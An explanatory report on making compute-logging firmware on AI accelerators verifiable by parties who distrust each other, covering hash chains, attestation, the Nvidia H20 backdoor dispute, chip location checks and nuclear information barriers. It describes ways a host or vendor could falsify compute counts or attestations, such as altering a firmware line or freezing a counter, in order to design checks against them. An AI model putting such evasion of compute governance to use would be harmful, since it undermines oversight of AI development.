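# Making AI chip logging firmware auditable by governments and inspectors who do not trust each other

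## What the logging firmware does and what each side must be able to check

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models, most commonly a graphics processor (GPU) in a data centre. Logging firmware is low-level code on such a chip that would count how much computation the chip performs and write the count into a signed record. The count matters because some AI rules depend on the amount of computation used. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

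The host operates the chips, and the inspector relies on the log. The inspector may be a foreign government, a rival firm or a treaty body. The vendor designs the chip and normally writes its firmware.

The log is still a proposal, though most of the components it needs exist. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even NVIDIA's H100, a high-end data-centre accelerator, has no sealed logging. Ansari considers on-chip metering technically plausible but says there are no working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years before enough chips in use had it.

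### From a counter to a signed entry

An accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units and some small control processors that start the chip, manage its memory and power, and exchange messages with its server. Firmware is the code these control processors run. *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports of 10 to 40 such processors on each NVIDIA GPU.

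A usage counter is simpler. It is a hardware register that goes up whenever a certain event happens, such as a multiplication or a read from memory. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, but they exist for debugging and were not designed to resist an owner trying to falsify them.

For a counter's readings to serve as evidence, the chip also needs a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs the readings with a private key, which should never leave the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a security module on the chip generates the key pair and the outside party receives the public key before any measurement starts. Meters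 then record clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and the chip signs the readings.

The count in the register rises as the arithmetic units work. The firmware reads the register, subtracts the previous reading, and puts the difference into an entry with a serial number and a time. It then links the entry to all earlier ones, signs the result, and passes it to the host's server, which stores it or forwards it to the inspector.

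The tying is the job of a hash chain. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and for a good one nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The firmware keeps one such string, h, and updates it with every entry:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)`

The two bars mean that the firmware joins the old string and the new entry end to end before hashing. Both sides record the starting value h_0 at installation. If someone later changes entry 3, h_3 and every h after it come out different. The chip therefore needs to protect only the latest h, and the entries can sit on an ordinary disk. NVIDIA documents a similar scheme in the switch units that connect its servers. As a unit starts, firmware adds each measurement of the start-up code to a running register in a separate security chip, which later signs the register's contents.

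A valid signature over h_i shows only that whoever holds the private key committed to exactly these i entries in this order. The entries could still contain false counts, and the host could be withholding later entries. There could also be a second log. If the host can restore the chip's memory to its state at minute 500, it can have the chip sign a different history from that point and show each version to a different audience.

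Known methods address freshness and forks. The inspector can send a nonce, a random number that the chip must include in its next signature, so that the chip cannot reuse an old one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also proposes a securely stored count of all the certificates a chip has issued, so that inspectors can tell if any are missing. Cryptography protects an entry only from the moment the firmware writes it, so inspectors need other evidence that the entry was true when written.

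### Secure boot, attestation and the trusted computing base

Firmware is often stored in flash memory next to the chip, where a determined host could overwrite it. Secure boot is the usual defence. When the chip powers on, it first runs its boot ROM, a small program fixed at manufacture. The boot ROM checks the vendor's signature on the next piece of firmware against a key the chip already holds, and starts that piece only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the one after it. Petrie and Aarne describe a companion feature, rollback protection, in which the chip stores a minimum version number and will not start anything older, so the host cannot bring back an early release with a known vulnerability.

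Secure boot restricts who can supply the code, but it doesn't show which of the vendor's many signed versions the chip is running. To find that out, the inspector needs attestation. As the chip starts, it computes a firmware hash, a short fingerprint of the exact binary, for each piece it loads, and it signs the list of hashes on request. NVIDIA's H100 supports both secure boot and attestation. The user of a confidential-computing session on the H100 can check the signed report and go ahead only if it is correct.

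Both features belong to the trusted computing base, all the hardware and code that must work correctly for the log to be believable. For a log of one counter, this base includes the counter circuit and the wires to it, the control processor, the boot ROM, the logging firmware, the clock, the key store, and any other firmware that can write to the same memory. It does not include the server's operating system, which can delete or delay entries but cannot forge one without the key.

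The "any other firmware" item is hard to audit. A logging program might be only a few hundred lines long, but if it shares a processor with the rest of the chip's management code, an auditor has to examine all of that code too. Baker and colleagues note that NVIDIA's GPUs have no dedicated security module and use a broader "GPU System Processor" instead.

### Opposed fears

The inspector fears a false count. Monfared and colleagues say that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. The host also has the chips on site, so it can attack them physically as well as through software. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature, so that an unprotected chip accepts the replacement.

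The host has two fears, and leakage is the more obvious one. Counts by the minute show when a training run started, how long it lasted and roughly how large it was. The host can soften this by sending only h_i and keeping the entries until a dispute. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain the general technique, a cryptographic commitment, in which a party fixes its data now and reveals a small part later. (A bare count is a poor secret, however. An inspector who knows h_(i-1) could hash every plausible count until one matched, so each entry would also need a random value that the host keeps.)

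The firmware might add information to the log that is more sensitive than what the log contains by design. According to the account that Petrie and Aarne cite, the GPU System Processor has access to everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. Firmware running there could read model weights and leak them a few bits at a time in the low digits of a timestamp. It could also hide them in the signatures, since many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature for the same message.

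The host also fears remote shutdown. Firmware that counts operations needs only one more `if` statement to stop the chip when the total passes a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes pairing operation counting with an automatic halt at a set threshold. O'Gara and colleagues discuss licences that expire after a certain amount of computation, so that the owner has to go back to a regulator for another. A host that has agreed only to counting will want evidence that the firmware has no shutdown function, and it is harder to show that a function is absent than that one is present. The inspector can concentrate on the path the count takes, while the host has to worry about every instruction that could read its memory or stop its chips, even those unrelated to logging.

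Both the host and the inspector have reason to fear the vendor and the government that can give it orders. The vendor holds the key that signs firmware, so it can replace the audited logging code once the audits are over, and that government may force it to. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Chip Security Act, a US Senate bill that would require "chip security mechanisms" on controlled AI chips before export, possibly including regular check-ins with a server to confirm location. CSIS asks whether measures like these will preserve global trust in American technology. A foreign host would ask what else the same order could put on the chip, and a foreign inspector of American data centres would ask whether a different order could make the firmware report low counts.

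### Five links of evidence

An honest log needs five separate claims to hold. They fail in different ways, and different kinds of work support them.

1. The source link: the source code does what the vendor claims and nothing else. Reviewers read it, or someone writes a formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the code meets a written specification.
2. The build link: the binary comes from that source. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the source and get the same binary, bit for bit.
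3. The boot link: the chip runs that binary, and goes on running it. Secure boot and attestation supply the evidence.
4. The silicon link: the physical chip matches its published design, with no extra circuit and no different boot ROM.
5. The counter link: the counters give the firmware true values.

An accurate report of the firmware a chip booted in the morning does not show what it is running in the afternoon. Baker and colleagues suggest, among other options, a hardware counter that can only increase and does so on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. They also call the record of hardware security features mixed at best, citing several cases in which individual researchers on small budgets broke the protections of leading companies.

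The silicon link looks the hardest to check at present. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, and no way to show that two chips are identical. An inspector can therefore take apart only some of the chips and must use statistics to draw conclusions about the rest. An open design is not enough, because the published security block could be a decoy. Baker and colleagues point out that someone has to confirm that the block is connected to the rest of the chip and doing its job.

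The counter link is separate from the silicon link because a chip can match its design perfectly and still miscount. The design may leave one type of arithmetic unit out of its count, or let the host's driver clear the register. The counter's accuracy may also be unknown. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found no accuracy specification in NVIDIA's documentation for the energy counter on the GA100, the chip in its A100 accelerator. The stated figure of plus or minus 5% applies to power readings on two much older generations.

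### One counter and one altered line

Suppose the firmware reads a single 64-bit counter of arithmetic operations once a minute. Its core would be about six lines:

```
now   = read_counter()
delta = now - last
last  = now
entry = (i, time, delta)
h     = H(h || entry)
send(entry, h, sign(key, h))
```

The A100 has a peak rate of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a fully busy minute adds about 1.87 × 10^16 to the counter. A 64-bit register holds about 1.84 × 10^19 before it returns to zero, which takes a little over 16 hours at that rate. Subtracting the previous reading from the current one still gives the right answer if the counter has returned to zero once in between, as long as the subtraction also uses 64 bits. A missed reading doesn't make the total wrong, because the next difference includes the missed minute.

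If the second line is changed to `delta = (now - last) / 2`, every entry is still well formed, the chain is intact and every signature is valid. But a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations is logged as 0.8 × 10^25, which falls below the EU's threshold. Which link exposes this depends on where the halving occurs.

| Where the halving sits | Link that fails | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
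| In the published source | Source | A reviewer reads the line, or a proof that `delta` equals `now - last` fails |
| In the binary only; the published source is clean | Build | An independent build gives a different firmware hash |
| In a second binary, which the vendor signed but never published | Boot | The hash in the attestation differs from the published one |
| In a hidden circuit that divides the value on its way to the firmware | Silicon | Examination of sampled chips against the design |
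| In the counter's published design, which covers only half the arithmetic units | Counter | A test job with a known number of operations comes out at half |

A competent reviewer would see the halving at once. A subtler change deletes `last = now` and puts `last = read_counter()` at the very end, after the signing. The log then misses every operation the chip's arithmetic units perform while the control processor hashes and signs. If that gap lasts 30 milliseconds, the log loses a negligible 0.05%, but if the host can flood the control processor with other requests until the gap lasts six seconds, the log loses 10%. A reviewer could easily take the change for carelessness, and the vendor could claim it was carelessness if anyone noticed. A proof would catch it only if the specification required that no operation fall between two entries.

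The host can also tamper with the counter instead of the firmware. Resetting the register to zero is easy to detect, because the next subtraction usually gives a number far higher than the chip could reach in a minute. Stopping the register for an hour is harder to detect, because the log then shows an idle chip, and chips are sometimes idle in normal use. The inspector needs a second source of information to catch this. Petrie and Aarne suggest power readings, which are difficult to fake without physical changes, and more generally several independent measurements that an attacker would have to falsify together.

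### When the vendor signs the attestation

With attestation, the chip reports a hash of the firmware it has loaded, under a signature that nobody without the signing key can forge, and an inspector compares that hash with the expected one. This gets around much of the difficulty only if the inspector trusts whoever controls the key.

A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the steps for checking a GPU of the H100's generation. The checker generates a nonce and asks the driver for a report. The driver passes the request to the GPU System Processor, which returns signed measurements. The checker then validates the chain of certificates behind the GPU's key, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with reference values. Almost every step depends on NVIDIA, which certifies the key, writes the firmware that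 answers the request, and publishes the reference values. According to NVIDIA, a successful check establishes that the hardware is genuine and is running authentic NVIDIA firmware, but authentic firmware can still report half the true count.

This protects against a dishonest host much better than against a dishonest vendor. If the vendor is honest and the chip withstands physical attack, the host cannot run altered firmware and pass it off as genuine. But a dishonest vendor could sign altered firmware and publish that binary's hash as the reference. It could also issue a certificate for a key that it keeps on an ordinary computer, then sign whatever reports it likes without any chip. Or it could build a boot ROM that reports the genuine firmware's hash while loading altered code.

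Reproducible builds address the false reference value, because the inspector can compute the correct hash from source code it has read. They don't address the copied key or a boot ROM that misreports what it loaded. The underlying problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is that the firmware attests to itself in secure boot, so malicious firmware might go undetected. They suggest physically scanning the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part that holds the first stage.

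Another option is to end the vendor's sole authority over updates. Petrie and Aarne want chips that accept an update only when enough of the parties named in advance have approved it, which could mean the vendor, the host's government and the inspector together. That would stop a vendor, or a government pressuring one, from secretly replacing the logging firmware after the audit. But the approval rule is code that depends on a boot ROM the vendor designed and had manufactured, so the inspector would still have to check whether the ROM in the chip matches the published design.

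## Nvidia's H20 chips and China's demand for proof of no backdoor

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market after the US restricted exports of better ones. The regulator wanted evidence that the chip had no backdoor, a hidden way past its normal security controls. China had to judge closed firmware from a vendor that answers to a rival state, as a foreign government hosting chips with logging firmware would, although this dispute was not about usage logs.

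### The summons and the denial

The regulator told Nvidia to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua that China Daily published, calls these "relevant proof materials". A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but a formal cybersecurity review can follow. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, and some operators of Chinese critical infrastructure then had to stop doing business with it.

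The regulator's grounds were that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature.

The first ground is easy to confirm. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told officials to explore "new and existing location verification features" on AI chips, as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

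The second ground is much weaker. "Mature" could mean that engineers know how to build such functions or that chips on sale contain them, and only the latter would be a backdoor. The regulator named no expert, component or test. iTnews' *Nvidia says its chips have no 'backdoors'* noted that the regulator did not say what the backdoor risks might be.

Nvidia denied the charge at once. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips contain no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). In August the company published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which includes no source code, design document or outside audit. Neither side is known to have published technical evidence about the H20, though Nvidia may have given the regulator some in private.

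### Nvidia's case and the regulator's

Most of the August post argues against built-in controls in general. Nvidia says a remote off switch would help hackers, because anyone who learned to operate it could disable every chip that had one, including GPUs in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and data centres. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip from the US National Security Agency with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws that could have let attackers tamper with the chip, and users distrusted it because of the government access. Nvidia also distinguishes a hardwired switch from a phone's remote wipe, which the owner chooses to turn on. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

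This is a good argument against a kill switch. It applies less directly to a counter, which cannot stop anything, although the keys and update channel behind a counter would also attract attackers. The argument also gives customers no way to check that the switch is absent. The post lists "independent validation" among the proper methods of product security, but it doesn't name anyone who has validated the H20.

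The regulator never explained its reasoning at length, so we have to infer it from what it asked for. A vendor under a secret order from its government would issue the same denial as an honest vendor, so a customer cannot use the denial to tell them apart. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that foreign manufacturers might embed backdoors during design and later trigger them with specific signals.

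The regulator may have had other motives. iTnews reported that Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, thought the warning was probably a symbolic response to similar objections from Washington. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) as in line with international practice. Neither view affects the technical question of whether anyone outside Nvidia could have tested the company's denial. It is fair to criticise the regulator for not saying what evidence would have satisfied it.

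### What an outsider can inspect

Since 2022, Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver, the part of the server's operating system that communicates with the GPU. A host can read this source, compile it and load the result, so it can check the source and build links itself and know what its server has loaded. An inspector from another country gets much less assurance, because the host could load a different driver after the inspector leaves. The driver is also outside the trusted computing base of a log that the chip signs. In recent GPU generations, the driver offloads much of the work of managing the GPU to the GPU System Processor.

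The firmware for that processor comes with the driver as a signed binary of tens of megabytes, without source code. The source and build links therefore both fail for an outsider, who has no code to read or compile. The host can still hash the file and compare it with other customers' copies, which would expose a special version sent only to China. Specialists can also disassemble an unencrypted binary into processor instructions, but this is slow for tens of megabytes, and they could miss a well-disguised trigger.

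The GPU System Processor is one of several control cores that use RISC-V, an instruction set (the list of commands a processor understands) that anyone may implement. Because the instruction set is public, standard disassembly tools work on the code. But Nvidia keeps its circuit design, the boot ROM and most of the firmware on these cores private.

Attestation covers only the boot link, and it does not protect against a function that Nvidia put in the firmware. Nvidia also does the checking in the monitoring service it now offers to data centres. Its cloud service compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

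| Part of the GPU system | Source link | Build link | Boot link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel driver | Anyone can read it | The host can compile it | The host can check its own server; a distant inspector cannot |
| GPU System Processor firmware | Closed | No independent build is possible | The chip checks Nvidia's signature |
| Firmware on other RISC-V cores | Mostly closed | No independent build is possible | Rests on Nvidia's boot ROM and keys |
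| Attestation | The checking tool is open; the code that answers on the chip is closed | The reference values come from Nvidia's own builds | Shows a match with what Nvidia intended |

Even without the source code, a host can block most remote commands and most data leaks by isolating the server and data-centre network through which a GPU normally reaches the outside world. Isolation would not stop a timer that disables the chip on a set date, or a trigger hidden in a driver update or in ordinary input data.

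Firmware updates can also make a denial out of date. Wccftech reported in December 2025 that Nvidia says no feature in its GPUs allows the company or any remote actor to disable them. That may be true of the firmware shipping that month, but Nvidia's next signed release could add such a feature. The host could refuse the release, but would then miss its security fixes.

### A proof that only the vendor can run

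Nvidia reportedly writes some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language. SPARK's tools can prove mathematically that a program is free of certain errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Attackers often exploit these errors, so using SPARK probably makes the chips harder to break into.

A vendor's formal proof about its firmware does little for the Chinese regulator. An inspector needs the source code, the written specification and the proof tool to rerun it. Without the source, the inspector also cannot tie the proof to the binary on the chip, and so has only another assurance from the vendor.

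The content of the proof matters as well. Many SPARK proofs establish that a program has no run-time errors, and a kill switch need not contain any. A line that stops the chip when a licence expires can pass, because it overflows nothing and touches no forbidden memory. So can a line that halves a usage count. The proof would have to cover a specification that rules out shutdown, and the inspector would have to agree that the specification captures what it fears. (The later section on formally verified firmware explains what such proofs can establish.)

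### Fleet Intelligence and location checks

In December 2025, four months after saying its chips contained no spyware, Nvidia announced software that sends data about GPUs to a cloud service. Nvidia said the service was opt-in and repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available at no charge. Its agent, a small program on the host server, collects readings such as power, temperature and utilisation and sends them to the service.

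Nvidia has published the agent's source code. Version 1.2.1, released on 28 April 2026, is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse the code (Nvidia, 2026). A host can also have the agent write its output to a local file to see what it would send. People worried about leaks therefore have better evidence about the agent than about the chip's own firmware.

However, the agent only relays readings from other software. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, a reading passes from the GPU to the driver, then to a management library called NVML, then to a monitoring program called DCGM, and then to the agent. Nvidia describes DCGM as open source, but Nvidia's *DEB Installation* requires a DCGM package with "proprietary" in its name. The path starts with closed firmware on the GPU. Inspectors who read the agent's source code can confirm that it passes readings on unchanged,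 but not that the readings are correct.

Fleet Intelligence monitors the H20 but offers no attestation for it. Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* explains that the H20 is a cut-down H100, which makes it a Hopper chip. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

Nvidia's documents are less clear about how Fleet Intelligence establishes a chip's location. None of the packages listed for the agent has a name that refers to location, though the function could be part of another package or run on Nvidia's servers. In December 2025, TRT World cited an Nvidia official who described estimating location from communication delays with servers the company runs.

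The principle is simple. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply, and the server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip at most 100t kilometres away:

`distance ≤ 100 km × t`

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur and the server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The host can add delay to make the chip look farther away, but it cannot make a signal travel faster. It could, however, extract the chip's key and answer from a computer near the server.

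This location check requires less trust in firmware than a usage log would. The server measures the time itself, so the chip only has to keep its key secret. With a usage log, the firmware would supply the count as well as the signature.

Monitoring software can also leak information without a backdoor. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 Nvidia B300 accelerators, which US rules bar from export to China, inside the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava found them through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool that outsiders can often reach and that does not always require a password. Lava could not tell where the chips were physically located. The way the operator had set up ordinary software revealed which controlled chips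 a Chinese state company was running, and a host has reason to fear that a log could reveal the same information.

### The position in late 2026

The US proposals that the regulator cited have moved closer to becoming law. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill, calling its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical talks that they could of course track the chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

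By 11 November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final package, as Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress still had to pass the package.

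The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Infobae, site inspections and sworn company statements would be acceptable alternatives to a signal from the chip, and the act would not give anyone the power to disable a diverted chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

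On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that specialist GPU cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, so that American export officials could audit the identity and location of their chips. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reported that the system already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The software is still visible to the customer and has no stated ability to switch anything off, so the announcement doesn't contradict Nvidia's 2025 denial. But it weakens the argument that customers consent to the monitoring, because these cloud providers can no longer decline it if they want Nvidia's chips.

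Beijing has responded mainly by discouraging or delaying Chinese firms' purchases of Nvidia chips. In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to people cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) describes how the Chinese government was slow to approve purchases of the more powerful H200 after President Trump allowed its sale in December 2025. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, Eastland reports. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so these decisions are poor evidence of how seriously its regulator takes the backdoor risk. The regulator does not appear to have published any finding on the H20.

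Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Under such a law, a foreign host could no longer ask for evidence that its chips have no remote control. It would instead need to know who can issue and withdraw licences, and whether the firmware that checks them does anything else.

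## Nuclear warhead measuring devices built to be trusted by two states

China's regulator could not test Nvidia's denial, and Nvidia could hardly have proved it without opening its firmware to a rival state. Nuclear-weapon states faced a similar problem decades earlier. If a treaty limits the total number of warheads, inspectors have to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead, but the radiation they would measure to do so would also reveal its design. Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories and universities have built instruments meant to identify warheads while keeping their designs secret.

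### A device that shows only pass or fail

Arms-control specialists call this kind of warhead measuring device an information barrier. It measures the secret object, compares the result with criteria both states agreed beforehand, and keeps the measurements inside, showing only whether the object passed, usually with a green or red light. The barrier also includes procedures, such as rules on who may handle the device and when, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

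Most of these instruments record gamma rays, because each isotope of plutonium or uranium emits them at characteristic energies. An attribute system checks whether a property meets a threshold, such as a plutonium mass of more than 2 kilograms. A template system compares the spectrum (the number of gamma rays at each energy) with one recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might choose that warhead at random from those on deployed missiles.

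Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. The drawback is that someone has to store the template between inspections, and the template is normally secret too. Templates may not always need to be secret, however. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, note that the best-known American template system needs only 16 numbers to recognise an item, and that experiments have shown a way to match items to templates without revealing classified information.

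### Authentication and certification

A joint US-UK report from the US National Nuclear Security Administration defines the two kinds of confidence that a barrier has to produce. Authentication is how the inspector becomes confident that nobody has altered the equipment and that it reports the true state of the object. Certification is how the host becomes confident that the equipment is safe and will not reveal secrets. Usage varies, even among arms-control specialists. The UK government, for example, has described "equipment authentication" as approval by both the host and the inspector. Chip engineers use "authentication" more narrowly, to mean checking an identity or a signature.

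A device can fully satisfy the host without giving the inspector any evidence. In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visiting the United States saw a green light that was supposed to confirm that weapon components were real. One of them said it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, tells the story in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*. The Americans owned the weapon, had built the machine and controlled the room, so they could have made the light turn on whenever they liked.

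Letting the inspector open the machine hurts certification. If the inspector spends a day alone with the circuit boards, the host will worry that the inspector has added a transmitter and will want a day alone with the machine afterwards. That gives the host time to add something of its own, so the inspector will want another day. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) observes that both parties will typically want the final access.

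The same conflict returns after the measurement. The inspector would most like to take apart the machine that produced the green light, but the host won't let it leave because its memory may now hold secrets.

Testing doesn't solve this problem. Keith Tolk of Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, told a Norwegian study group in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (2007) that performance testing will not detect a hidden switch, a feature that makes a device work correctly in tests but give altered results in real use. The test job suggested earlier for checking an accelerator's counter would likewise miss a counter that reports half the true count only after a trigger that the job doesn't contain.

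Tolk also describes a leak that needs no malicious code. If the device takes less time to collect its gamma rays, the inspector can infer that the source is stronger.

Most of the design principles that MacArthur and colleagues list help both sides. The device should be simple and modular, do nothing beyond its task, and be documented well enough for an outsider to build a copy. Neither side should be able to put in a component that the other doesn't understand.

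### The UK-Norway device

In 2007, Britain and Norway began to design an information barrier together. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment worked with several Norwegian laboratories. Britain has nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help Norway, which has none, acquire them. Both countries say that the partners never discussed or used any information that could help a state acquire nuclear weapons.

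The UK and Norway agreed on one design and built two prototypes from it, one in each country (Høibråten 2011, *NWS and NNWS*). Each had a gamma-ray detector and a control unit that showed green if fissile material was present and red if not. The early exercises used a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium. The two countries then developed a version that measures plutonium itself.

The electronics are standard commercial components. The plutonium version processes its data on an ATmega2560, a cheap 8-bit microcontroller, and its software and circuit diagrams are freely available (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*). Because the parts are commercial, each state can buy its own and compare them with those in the machine. However, neither state made the microcontroller, so both depend on its manufacturer.

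The plutonium version checks a single attribute. Plutonium made for weapons consists mostly of the isotope plutonium-239, with a small share of plutonium-240. A state may regard the exact mix as secret, so the device estimates both amounts from the gamma rays and tests only whether their ratio is high enough:

`green if (plutonium-239 / plutonium-240) > agreed threshold`

A Russian device from the same period gives one possible value for such a threshold. According to Yan and Glaser, it required less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which is a ratio above 10 in the formula.

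In autumn 2012 the partners tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, in front of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. The samples weighed hundreds of grams and had a range of isotope ratios. The partners then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognised plutonium standards. They used the results to estimate how often the device would wrongly show green or red in a laboratory, but their working paper does not give the rates.

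The partners rely mainly on joint design for confidence in the hardware and software. Before building the device, both sides agree on a thorough specification of the data it will collect, the analysis it will run, and every aspect of its hardware and software. The specification should cover the device's whole life, including how it gets into the building and what happens to it afterwards.

The partners also wrote the software twice, once in Ada, a high-level language that a compiler translates into binary code, and once in assembly code, in which each line corresponds closely to one processor instruction. Both versions do the same mathematics. The partners wanted to find out which would be easier to authenticate, but the working paper doesn't report an answer. Ada makes the source link easier to check because it is easier to read, but a reader also has to trust the compiler. Assembly is laborious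 to read, but it makes the build link easier to check because an inspector could compare it with the binary almost line by line.

In 2015, the device worked in a laboratory with known samples, but the partners were still considering how to interpret a green light from an object whose ratio they did not know. Authenticating the equipment and then guarding it to keep the authentication valid was elaborate and time-consuming. The partners called the device a research tool and said that several factors would make it hard to use in the field.

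A role-playing exercise in 2010 had already shown that a trusted detector is not enough if inspectors know too little about its surroundings. Norwegians played inspectors at a British weapons site and had to plan how they would use a detector with an information barrier. For security reasons, the British hosts would not describe how the warhead container was built or say much about the room. The inspectors began to ask whether the host could fool the detector from outside, and they never arrived at a suitable inspection plan. Høibråten adds that the device cannot confirm that the object first presented is the declared weapon, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also turn the light green.

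### Choosing from identical copies

MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed a way to give both sides something close to the last look. Its six steps are:

1. Both states develop the device together.
2. The host builds or receives several identical copies and certifies them all.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. Any others go into storage under both states' seals.
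4. The inspector examines the take-home copies in its own laboratory, for as long as it likes.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The host has had its private look at the machine that will measure the warhead. The inspector hasn't, but it has examined duplicates that the host could not tell apart from that machine in advance. A host that wants to cheat has to alter every copy, and then the laboratory has a chance to find the alteration. Or it can alter a few and hope that the inspector picks one of them for the measurement and none of them for the laboratory. (The later section on checking chips against their design works out how many samples an inspector needs.)

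Tolk says that random selection cannot be used once a device has measured a sensitive item, and that the laboratory tests often destroy the sample. He would combine random selection with blind buys, which are anonymous purchases that make it harder for an adversary to slip in altered parts, and he would buy compilers the same way. He would also buy enough microprocessors at the start for the whole inspection regime, preferably from one production lot, so that inspectors have fewer variants to study.

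American laboratories developed the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System between 2005 and 2008. Yan and Glaser report that it used commercial hardware and software, with anonymous purchasing and random selection to increase trust. Kütt and Glaser point out that its main computer ran Windows XP Embedded. Anonymous purchasing reduces the risk that someone has tampered with a particular copy of an operating system, but it does not protect against a weakness that every copy has.

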